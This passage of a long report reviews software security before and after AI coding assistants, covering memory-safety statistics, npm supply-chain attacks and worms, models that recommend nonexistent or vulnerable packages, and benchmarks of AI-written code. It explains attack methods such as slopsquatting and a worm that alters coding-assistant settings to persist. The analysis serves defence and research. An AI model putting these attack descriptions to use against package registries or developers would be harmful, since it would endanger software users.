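Memory-safety errors still dominate in Chrome. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one release in October 2026 fixed 163 memory-corruption bugs and 125 use-after-free bugs. If the two groups do not overlap, they make up 82 per cent of the 353 fixes. One release is a small sample, and AI systems now do some of the searching for bugs, which may change the mix of bugs found.

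The share of vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety errors can fall, as it has in Android. Around 2019 Android's developers began to write more of their new code in memory-safe languages, which rule out most of these errors. In Rust, the main replacement for C and C++, an ordinary attempt to copy a 500-byte caption into a 32-byte space stops the program before anything is overwritten. PL/I gave Multics a similar protection fifty years earlier. According to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), memory-safety errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

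The share of memory-safety flaws can fall just because other flaws increase, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024, when Google projected 36 for the full year. Together with the shares, these counts imply that Android's total fell from roughly 290 flaws to 150, while flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 to 115. Rust reduced memory-safety flaws, as its supporters promised, but did not prevent other kinds of mistakes.

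The 2025 share may already be out of date. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single month with more fixes than those figures imply for all of 2024.

### Why changing only new code works

Android's developers left most of the old C and C++ code in place. The number of flaws still fell, because people kept finding and fixing old flaws and the developers added fewer new ones after the change.

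Suppose programmers add 100 memory-safety flaws a year, and each survives for 2.5 years on average, the figure Google used in a simulation. The code then settles at about 250 flaws, with 100 going in and 100 coming out each year. Now all new code switches to a safe language. If people find the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year, the number left after *t* years is

250 × e^(−*t*/2.5)

After five years about 34 are left, and people find only about 14 a year, though nobody has rewritten any old code. With the longer average lifetime of 4.1 years from Alexopoulos and colleagues, the code would start with about 410 flaws and still have about 120 after five years. In Google's simulation, the code doubled in size every six years and the switch took ten years, so the amount of unsafe code kept growing for a while, but the number of flaws still dropped.

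By the same formula, five-year-old code should have 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Google concludes that the problem is overwhelmingly in new code and that rewriting old code brings diminishing returns.

The OpenBSD data fits this less well. Code from before the study made up at least 61 per cent of the final version and accounted for 62 per cent of the reported flaws, about what one would expect if age made no difference. Ozment and Schechter also could not fit this type of curve to their data. The formula also relies on the lifetimes of flaws that people found. Code does not become safer through age alone, and if AI systems now find many overlooked flaws in old code, that code was more dangerous than the formula implies.

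Android's decline was measured and does not depend on the formula, but it did not come from a controlled experiment. Google was also making its old code safer over the same years, and thinks this may have contributed to the decline.

Vander Stoep also reports that Android's approximately 5 million lines of Rust had produced one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which the team caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and a rate based on one case is very uncertain. These rates also depend heavily on what people count. The OpenBSD study found 6.6 vulnerabilities of all kinds per million lines, in code written mostly in C. Even so, the gap between the languages is so large that it would probably remain after substantial corrections.

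Rust does not prevent every memory-safety bug. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the language normally forbids. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes memory-safety bugs that Microsoft researchers found in Rust's standard libraries. Some of these bugs could affect programs that contain no unsafe code of their own.

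Ross Anderson's economic argument assumes that security slows a company down, so the most surprising part of the Android result may be that Rust did not seem to slow developers down. They had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but nobody assigned the work to a language at random, and easier jobs may have gone to Rust.

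### Programmers under observation

Version histories show what programmers got wrong but rarely why. Experiments can help explain the reasons, and they provide a human baseline for judging AI-written code.

Naiakshina and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, asked 20 computer science students to program the registration page of a university social network. To store passwords securely, a program puts each one through a slow, one-way calculation called hashing and saves only the result, so a thief who steals the database cannot simply read the passwords. The researchers told half the students to store passwords securely. They did not mention security to the other half, and none of those students stored passwords securely.

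Because several students said they would have done better for a real company, the team hired 43 freelance programmers online for a similar job, which the freelancers believed was real, and published the results in 2019. Eighteen of them first delivered a program that stored passwords as readable text, and 15 of those 18 were in the half that had received no instruction about security. The researchers then asked for secure storage. Asking for security helped, but many freelancers did not know how to provide it. In the final versions, 12 of the 43 used bcrypt or PBKDF2, which are meant for passwords. Ten used MD5, which was long out of date, and eight used Base64, which only rewrites text in a form that anyone can reverse.

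Programmers usually look up what they don't know. In *You Get Where You're Looking For*, Acar and colleagues (2016) gave 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, short tasks such as storing login details or setting up an encrypted connection. One group could use only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Another could use only Android's official documentation, a third only books, and a fourth anything. The Stack Overflow group's code was significantly less secure than that of the documentation and book groups. But it worked significantly more often than the documentation group's, which helps explain why people use the site. Only 17 per cent of the 139 Stack Overflow discussions that participants opened contained secure code.

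Insecure Stack Overflow answers also end up in products. Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from the site. They found such code in 15.4 per cent of the apps, around 200,000, and 97.9 per cent of those contained at least one insecure piece. A match doesn't prove that the app's developer copied from Stack Overflow, because the developer and the person who posted the code may both have taken it from somewhere else. An app may also contain insecure code that it never runs. The number of apps with insecure code is large even with a generous allowance for such cases.

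These experiments used small tasks, and in two of them many or all of the participants were students. Code reviewers at a company might catch a password stored in readable form before release. The human baseline also depends on whether participants were told to store passwords securely. An AI assistant that does so without being asked does better than all the uninstructed students, while one that needs a reminder has roughly the same weakness they did.

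### Known flaws that stay open

Organisations leave many known flaws unfixed, even in code they wrote themselves and could repair without waiting for a supplier. The security company Veracode scans its customers' applications for flaws, and its *State of Software Security* report for 2019 covered about 85,000 applications. The customers had fixed 56 per cent of the flaws the scans found. The median repair took 59 days, but the average was 171 because some flaws stayed open for a very long time. Both figures leave out flaws that nobody had fixed, so they have the same bias as the lifetimes.

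Veracode's customers pay to have their code checked and are probably more careful than most. On the other hand, automated scans report many flaws that no attacker could use, and leaving those unrepaired may be sensible. Customers who scanned their code almost daily had a median repair time of 19 days, compared with 68 days for those who scanned once a month or less. Veracode has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells scans, and the difference may arise only because well-run teams both scan more often and repair faster.

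Security fixes also go wrong. Li and Paxson found that 7 per cent did not completely fix the vulnerability and nearly 5 per cent harmed the software in some other way. Those rates, rather than perfection, are the fair standard for patches written by AI.

These measurements support the claim that the weaknesses predate AI much better than the early reports do, because they show that the weaknesses were common as well as known. Before coding assistants existed, memory-safety errors already made up most of the recorded flaws at Microsoft and most of the serious ones in Chromium, and slow repair was normal. The evidence is strongest for large programs in C and C++, which researchers chose partly because they had enough recorded flaws to study. It is weaker on which flaws did the most harm, since none of these studies counted break-ins. The clearest improvement came in Android, where the programming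 language automated a check that people kept forgetting.

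## Dependency management before and after coding assistants

Developers can repair flaws in their own code, but a typical program also contains dozens of packages that other people wrote. *The Surprise of Multiple Dependency Graphs*, by Anugerah and Martin-Jones, reports that an average project on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, has more than 85 of these dependencies. The project's developers usually choose only a few of them, and a program called a package manager adds the rest.

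### How a package manager builds a dependency tree

Package managers download packages from a registry, an online collection such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or Maven Central for Java. Developers list the packages they want in a file called a manifest, usually with a range of acceptable versions. Most version numbers have three parts, and by convention developers raise the first when an update may break programs that use the package. In npm, the range ^1.4.0 covers every version from 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. The package manager chooses a version of each package in the manifest, then does the same for the packages listed in that package's own manifest, and so on until nothing is missing. Programmers call the result a dependency tree.

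Suppose the online shop from the caption story uses npm and lists only the photo-album component. The album needs the caption library, which needs a small package that decodes text. The shop installs all three on 1 March. On 12 April, the caption library's maintainer releases the patch. On 13 April, a thief breaks into the text decoder maintainer's account and publishes a version that steals passwords.

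| Layer | Package | Accepted versions | Installed on 1 March | New install on 14 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photo album | ^2.0.0 | 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 |
| 2 | Caption library | ^1.4.0 | 1.4.2 (flawed) | 1.4.3 (fixed) |
| 3 | Text decoder | ^3.0.0 | 3.1.0 (harmless) | 3.1.1 (malicious) |

A new install on 14 April removes one danger and introduces a worse one, even though nobody at the shop has changed anything, because npm and Python's pip normally choose the newest version in the range. Maven and Go choose the lowest, so new releases, good or bad, arrive only when a developer asks for them.

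npm users can get similar stability from a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in the tree. npm then installs those versions until somebody makes a new lock file. With a lock file from 1 March, the shop avoids the malicious decoder, provided that npm removes it before the shop updates in the autumn. But the shop also keeps the flawed caption library until then, a drawback of lock files that Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Small World with High Risks*.

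Even an update may not remove a flaw. Suppose the shop also uses a newsletter tool that requires version 1.4.2 of the caption library. npm installs two copies, the fixed one for the album and the flawed one for the newsletter tool. pip installs only one copy of each package, so the album and the newsletter tool would both use the flawed one. *why npm dependency trees are so big* (2026) attributes the size of npm's dependency trees to its tolerance of multiple versions. In the programming language Ruby, which also allows only one copy, a needlessly strict requirement blocks other people's updates, and they complain to the maintainer. In npm the install succeeds, so nobody has a reason to complain.

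### Counts from before coding assistants

If 50 libraries use the text decoder, 50 components use each library and 50 programs use each component, one bad release could reach 125,000 programs. Zimmermann and colleagues mapped the real dependencies among 676,539 npm packages, using data up to April 2018. The average package depended directly on 2.8 others, but anyone who installed it was trusting about 80 packages and 40 maintainers. More than 134,000 packages depended, directly or indirectly, on each of the five most influential packages. Over half of npm depended in the same way on packages from 20 maintainers.

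These figures are upper limits on what an attacker could reach, because the researchers counted connections between packages and ignored version ranges and lock files. npm is also an extreme case. Its network was the largest and fastest growing of the seven package collections that Decan, Mens and Grosjean compared in 2017. The core of Spring, a popular Java framework for websites, brought in ten other packages, while its JavaScript counterpart Express brought in 47.

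Developers were slow to update their dependencies. Kula, German and colleagues (2017), in *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, followed 4,659 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 81.5 per cent kept outdated dependencies. Of the developers they surveyed whose projects contained a vulnerable dependency, 69 per cent had not known about it, and those developers promptly replaced it once they found out. Ignorance therefore explains part of the delay, but developers also described updates as extra work that they were unlikely to prioritise.

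An outdated package is not necessarily vulnerable. Zimmermann and colleagues measured vulnerability directly and found that, for most of npm's history, 30 to 40 per cent of packages relied on code with a publicly known flaw, though many of those packages may never run the flawed code.

Companies that sell dependency checks find similar problems in commercial software. Sonatype, which also runs Maven Central, reviewed more than 1,500 applications around 2014 and found an average of 24 severe or critical flaws per application that came from components, according to Kula and colleagues. In its yearly audit report for 2021, Synopsys found at least one known vulnerability in 84 per cent of more than 1,500 commercial codebases. Both companies profit from alarm about dependencies, and Synopsys's sample is not representative because it mostly audits companies that are about to be bought, but their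 findings are consistent with the academic studies.

### Missing packages and missing patches

Some of the best-known dependency failures involved no malicious code. In March 2016, the developer of left-pad, an npm package of a few lines that adds spaces to the start of text, removed it from the registry after a dispute. A large share of npm's packages depended on it, directly or indirectly, and would no longer install. The growth of npm's dependency trees slowed at about that time, and Decan and colleagues suspect left-pad was the reason.

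In 2017, attackers broke into Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building websites. Equifax had already told its staff to install the patch, but its scan missed the vulnerable system. Old versions of Struts are still popular. Hackread's *Patch Now* cites Sonatype data showing that people downloaded versions with another flaw, found by an AI system, more than 387,000 times in one week. It also reports that 98 per cent of Struts downloads were versions that the developers no longer supported.

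The Log4Shell flaw, which became public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a Java component that keeps records of what a program does. If an attacker got certain text into those records, for example by typing it into a login form, Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Google counted more than 35,000 affected packages on Maven Central, most of which used Log4j only through another package. Many companies had to find out whether they used Log4j before they could patch it.

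In 2022, 40 per cent of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. By 2024 the share had fallen to 13 per cent. It was still 13 per cent in 2025, or about 39 million of nearly 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025).

SC Media describes the 2024 figure as a share of active installations, but Sonatype counts downloads. A system that rebuilds an old program every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a server that nobody updates adds none. The share of running machines with the flaw could therefore be higher or lower than the 2024 figure.

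Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that about 95 per cent of the vulnerable components people downloaded had a safer version available, and only about 0.5 per cent had no fix. The delay is therefore mainly in adopting fixes, and writing patches faster, with or without AI, would do little about these downloads.

### Malicious releases from trusted sources

Faster updates would have helped Equifax and the victims of Log4Shell, but they would have made several other incidents worse because the new releases introduced the danger.

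In 2018 an attacker persuaded the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, to hand over publishing rights, and then released a version that stole from users of a bitcoin wallet. The maintainer had no easy way to check the new volunteer's intentions. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that 5,466 other packages depended on event-stream, directly or indirectly, and that 1,165 packages had at least as many dependents, so the attacker had many equally good targets.

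In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers compromised the company's build system, which turns source code into a finished product. They inserted a backdoor during the build, and SolarWinds signed the resulting software and sent it to about 18,000 customers in 2020. A review of the stored source code would not have found the backdoor.

Dependency confusion exploits how package managers look up names. Many companies use private packages whose names do not exist on any public registry. If an outsider publishes a public package under the same name, some package managers install the public one without warning, especially if it has a higher version number. The security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the method in 2021 (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

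In 2024, an attacker compromised xz, a compression tool on most Linux systems that a single volunteer had maintained for years. The attacker, using the name Jia Tan, had contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired volunteer to share control. Jia Tan then released versions with a hidden way into machines that accept remote logins. A developer discovered it a few weeks later after noticing that logins had become slightly slow. Russ Cox, a programmer who has written a history of such attacks, says it appears to be the first major attack on the open-source supply chain. He suspects that people were either extremely lucky to catch it or have missed others.

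Projects commonly have only one or two maintainers. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) reports an average of 1.7 maintainers per package across 1.5 million npm packages. All these weaknesses existed before coding assistants were common, and some attackers exploited them through long, patient work without AI.

### Packages that models invent

Language models sometimes tell programmers to install packages that do not exist. Attackers can register such a name and publish malicious code under it for programmers to install. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

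Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code for tasks based on Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages, then checked the recommended packages against the lists on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7 per cent named a package that did not exist. Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models.

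| Model | Study | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | Spracklen and colleagues | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek 1B, the best open model | Spracklen and colleagues | 13.6% |
| Average of the open models | Spracklen and colleagues | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 4.1% |
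| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | Churilov | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 5.0% |

The open model has caught up with the commercial models, which seem no better than in 2024. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking each model which packages its code needed, whereas Churilov took them from the code and the install commands. Churilov also used two of the cheaper commercial models. None of the five models Churilov tested could look anything up, and an agent that can search the registry may do much better.

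An attacker needs invented package names that recur. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated questions that had produced an invented name, 43 per cent of the names appeared in all ten repetitions and 39 per cent in none. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so registering one of them could catch users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that searching for such names on this scale costs about $1,160.

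People do install these packages. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending "huggingface-cli", although no package had that name, and published a harmless package under it. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, though automated systems that copy or scan packages probably account for some of the downloads.

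Few attackers seem to have registered invented package names so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers, or to defenders who reserve names to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

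Attackers have long registered package names that people type by mistake. Spracklen and colleagues cite more than 1,200 documented attacks with misleading package names over six years. Models also get package names wrong, and an attacker can predict these mistakes by querying the model the victim uses. The old remedy, a company's list of approved packages, still stops the attack, so models amplify an existing weakness, though the source of the errors is unusual. Checking only that a package exists is a much weaker defense. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the suspicious names already belonged to poor-quality lookalikes on PyPI.

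### Old versions from memory

Models also recommend outdated versions of real packages. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to state package versions. Of the tasks where a model stated versions, 37 to 56 per cent included one with a known vulnerability, depending on the model. In most cases the vulnerability was public before the model's training data ended. The models tended to recommend versions that were common in that data, and instructing them to choose safe ones made no meaningful difference. Supplying suitable versions from a source outside the model helped considerably.

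That experiment made models answer from memory, but agents can use a package manager to fetch the latest version. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that called for a package without mentioning one. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 chose a version other than the latest in 29 per cent of valid runs, and one running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39 per cent. The rate was zero for npm and PyPI, because the agents mostly used commands that fetch the newest version. It was 100 per cent for GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and releases automatically. The agents had no such command for it and specified, for example, version 4 of a component that had reached version 7.

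Both agents sometimes deliberately chose an old version for compatibility, as a careful person might. In another run, the DeepSeek agent saw the newest version of a database component but chose a much older one "for predictability".

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people across 117,062 dependency changes proposed in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already public vulnerability 2.46 per cent of the time, compared with 1.64 per cent for people. The agents' rate is far below the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment, partly because it counts single packages rather than whole tasks. Agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people's changes introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

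The comparison between agents and people is unclear because the study did not establish whether they were doing the same jobs. Human proposals averaged 9.6 dependency changes and agent proposals only 1.6, which suggests that the jobs differed. Even so, safer versions existed for 87 per cent of the agents' vulnerable choices, so better lookups would have prevented most of them.

These results show no new kind of weakness. Kula and colleagues found the same habit in human developers, and the fix is still to look up the current version and its known flaws. However, if many models suggest the same vulnerable version, it could spread to many projects at once, whereas people's preferences vary more.

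### Installing before anyone has looked

In Singla and colleagues' data, 45 per cent of the agents' dependency changes added a package. Adding an npm package can be dangerous even if the program never uses it, because the package may contain a script that runs during installation with all the permissions of the person who installs it.

If the shop's agent adds a malicious package and a colleague later rejects the change, the package doesn't reach customers. But its install script has already run on the programmer's computer and may have copied every password there. Programmers took the same risk before coding agents, because they also try out packages before review. But a programmer choosing a package may notice something odd about it, while an agent may install one whose name possibly nobody has seen. The usual protections, such as lists of approved packages and isolated machines without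 valuable passwords, also work for agents, and they matter more as agents install more packages unsupervised.

### Worms in the registries

Since 2025, attackers have combined automatic installation with stolen accounts. In September of that year, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread to more than 500 npm packages. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) explains how such worms work. When a programmer installs an infected package, a script searches the computer for credentials, including those that allow the programmer to publish packages. The worm uses these to publish infected versions of the programmer's own packages, which other people then install, so after the first break-in it spreads without the attacker doing anything more.

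One of the largest of these worms, ChainDrop, appeared in August 2026. According to a Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), it published 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. The attack began with keyv, a data-storage package with 154 million downloads a week. The attackers broke into the project's automated release process and used it to publish a malicious version 6.0.0, much as the SolarWinds attackers had used a build system. The worm then searched more than 140 places on each computer for credentials.

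TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a count of infected packages three times as high, from another security company. The two billion installs in Muncaster's (2026) *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* are the infected packages' normal monthly traffic. The number of infected computers would be far smaller, because many installs use a lock file or happened when no malicious version was available.

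More attacks followed in September. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) describes four npm releases containing a Shai-Hulud program that security companies had already documented. Later that month, a single worm hit both npm and PyPI. According to *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), it activated only when someone ran the infected code, so disabling installation scripts would not have stopped it.

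These worms need only stolen credentials, large dependency trees and automatic installs, all of which npm had by 2018. They arrived together with coding agents, but none of these reports shows that AI made them possible. Agents probably help the worms spread by installing more packages, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

ChainDrop did exploit AI tools in one way, by changing the settings files of two coding assistants, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, so that it could stay on the computer. It did the same to VS Code, an ordinary code editor, so even this was an old technique applied to new tools.

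### Automatic updates, and reasons to wait

Automated updates are the main defence against old dependencies. Programs such as Dependabot and Renovate check a project on a schedule and propose an update when a package has a newer version. They address the lack of awareness that Kula and colleagues found, but someone still has to accept the update and fix whatever it breaks. They also run only after a developer has shared the code, and by then an agent may have been running an old version for some time.

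AI could help most by repairing code that upgrades break. Among the vulnerable versions that agents chose in Singla and colleagues' study, 37 per cent needed an upgrade to a new major version, the kind most likely to break a program. An agent that rewrites the affected code and runs the tests could remove much of the work that developers avoid. However, Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 36,870 upgrade recommendations made with the help of language models, in which about 28 per cent of the suggested versions did not exist.

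Sharma and colleagues got better results by checking dependencies against the registry instead of relying on the model's memory. Their tool, YUL, is an ordinary program with no AI that checks every dependency an agent writes down. It blocks packages that do not exist and any version requirement that rules out the latest release, and gives the agent an alternative. When an agent first chose an outdated version, it ended up with the latest release in 93 per cent of the Claude runs and 96 per cent of the DeepSeek runs.

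But the latest version can be the dangerous one. While keyv 6.0.0 was the newest release on npm, a tool with YUL's rule would have rejected the harmless older version and instructed the agent to install the worm. Many projects now use a "cooldown" instead, which makes their update program wait some days before proposing a new release. Sharma and colleagues object that cooldowns keep projects on old versions longer.

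Whether it is better to delay an update or install it immediately depends on the threat. A week's delay protects against a worm that someone discovers within hours. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks, and it does little against quiet campaigns. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes one that had been publishing malicious npm packages since August 2023. Waiting a week to install a real security fix is risky if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, as Silvanovich expects.

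A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary releases but install security fixes at once, and Dependabot's cooldown already makes this exception. This exception depends on a published notice identifying which release fixes a vulnerability. If a maintainer repairs a flaw without one, the update program delays the fix like any other release.

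## Controlled tests of AI-written code

Researchers test the security of AI-written code in two ways. One is to give a model a fixed set of coding tasks and check its answers for flaws, which takes less work and is easy to repeat with each new model. The other is to give programmers some tasks, let only some of them use an assistant, and compare the security of their code. These studies are slow and have small samples, but they show what programmers do with a model's suggestions and how they perform without them.

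### The first experiments, 2021 and 2022

In June 2021 GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that completes code as the programmer types. That summer Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave it 89 unfinished programs for *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). Most were built around an entry on a public list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. One was a login page that Copilot could finish with code vulnerable to SQL injection. Copilot offered up to 25 completions for each, which produced 1,689 usable programs, and about 40 per cent of these were vulnerable. The researchers relied mainly on CodeQL, a static analyser, which searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. They looked only for the flaw each unfinished program was designed to test for, and did not check whether the code worked.

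*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) tested 47 participants, mostly students, on five short tasks. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
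| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a file's address began with the name of the permitted folder, "/safedir". An address such as "/safedir/../secrets" passes that check but leads outside the folder. On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. In the folder task, assistant users with insecure answers gave it an average trust score of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from those with secure answers.

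The result is less certain than its fame suggests. Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so each person shifts that group's percentages by about seven points. When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion. The researchers gave 58 students two weeks to write the 11 missing functions of a shopping-list program in C. Half of the students got suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers read all the code together to look for flaws, and they concluded that the assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line was no more than 10 per cent higher than the other group's. The model's suggestions accounted for about a third of the assisted students' code and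 about a third of their flaws.

### Why the user studies disagree

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Perry and colleagues' only C task, which was also the only one that resembled the shopping list, showed no clear harm either. Their other tasks depended on knowing particular facts, such as which library produces safe random numbers. Someone searching the web may find a warning about an unsafe library, while someone with an assistant may just take the code it offers. Flaws in C more often come from fiddly memory handling, which students get wrong with or without an assistant.

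The studies also counted different things. Perry and colleagues counted secure answers, while Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line, which does not reflect how much code each group wrote. In the Sandoval study, the assisted students finished 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe flaws, and an unassisted group of the same size finished 139, with 290. The assisted group's rate was only slightly higher, at 2.21 severe flaws per function against 2.09, but it produced 56 per cent more severe flaws in total. Nearly all of that increase came from finishing more code. Sandoval and colleagues' conclusion that language models "do not introduce new security risks" is therefore fair only as a statement about rates.

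*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested professionals with a newer model. The researchers hired 44 freelance programmers for two Java tasks: setting up an encrypted connection and letting a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Each participant did one task with Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers told participants that security would count.

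Nobody wrote a fully secure program, with or without Copilot. In the encryption task, 19 of the 22 unaided programmers and 18 of the 22 with Copilot allowed an outdated version of the encryption protocol, and all 44 left out the check that the server's certificate carries the right name. Only three unaided programmers and one Copilot user said that their connection was insecure.

This result is the closest to a tie on security, though the standard was so strict that Copilot could hardly have made matters worse. Copilot did increase the number of programs that worked. In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 programmers succeeded with it, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they took less than half the time. The number of working but insecure programs therefore doubled.

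### Veracode's 80 tasks

The most widely quoted figure on AI-written code comes from Veracode, whose scans of customers' applications showed how slowly organisations repair flaws. In 2025 it asked more than 100 models to complete 80 pieces of unfinished code. Each piece could be completed securely or insecurely, and Veracode did not mention security. The models introduced a flaw in 45 per cent of cases, according to Help Net Security's *AI can write your code*. The rate was highest for Java, at over 70 per cent.

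Veracode has repeated the test several times, and the average score has barely changed. In October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini passed 72 per cent of the security tests, the highest score until then (Veracode, 2025), while most new models from other companies scored between 50 and 59 per cent. In July 2026 GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 68 per cent, and Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the average at 56 per cent. That average covers every model tested since the programme began, so it would rise slowly even if new models were much better. But the new models were not much better on these tasks, and six of the 11 newest scored between 50 and 53 per cent. Models that reason at length before answering did slightly better than others, and model size made almost no difference.

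Pass rates differ widely between kinds of flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives a pass rate of 87 per cent for choosing sound encryption and 83 per cent for avoiding SQL injection, but only 15 per cent for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in other visitors' browsers, and 12 per cent for log injection, in which an attacker's input forges entries in a program's records. A test of only the first two would have averaged about 85 per cent, and a test of only the last two about 14 per cent. The overall pass rate of 56 per cent therefore depends at least as much on Veracode's choice of tasks as on the models.

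Veracode contrasts its security scores with a correctness rate of almost 100 per cent, but "correct" here means only that the code compiles. It is harder to determine whether the code does its job, and newer tests check this along with security.

### Attacking the finished program

*BaxBench* (2025) asks models to write 28 web-server programs in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. It checks whether each program works and then runs ready-made attacks against it. Even the strongest of the 11 models tested rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. This method avoids most of the false alarms of static analysis, because a successful attack demonstrates a flaw. It may still rate code as safer than it is, because code that withstands these attacks may be vulnerable to others.

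Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, applied the same idea to 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code around each flaw and asked an agent to write it again from a description that never mentions security. Each vulnerability appears three times, with a function, a file or a large part of the project missing, which makes 450 tasks. Six agents produced working code in 74 to 91 per cent of tasks. The agent that did best on security, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attacks in 25 per cent of tasks.

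One task was to write code that imports settings from an uploaded archive. An agent running the Chinese model Kimi K3 wrote it, ran 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug it found. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but all four attacks on it succeeded. It used the standard reader for the files' format, which lets whoever made a file decide what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same reader, and their code passed all the functional tests and withstood all four attacks.

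The agents did best on memory safety, where 34 per cent of attempts both worked and were secure. Fewer than 1 per cent succeeded when the flaw was exposing private data. Wu and colleagues think that agents write a length check because good code has one, but do not consider how somebody might attack the running program. That seems right, though the comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because a careful programmer would ask which data were private if the description didn't say, and the agents had no way to do so.

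These tasks are also harder than ordinary work, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities that were in large projects and had taken many changed lines to fix. Most of the vulnerabilities are public, so the models may have seen the flawed code in training. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw, which is not possible when an agent writes something new.

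### Flaws that agents copy from nearby code

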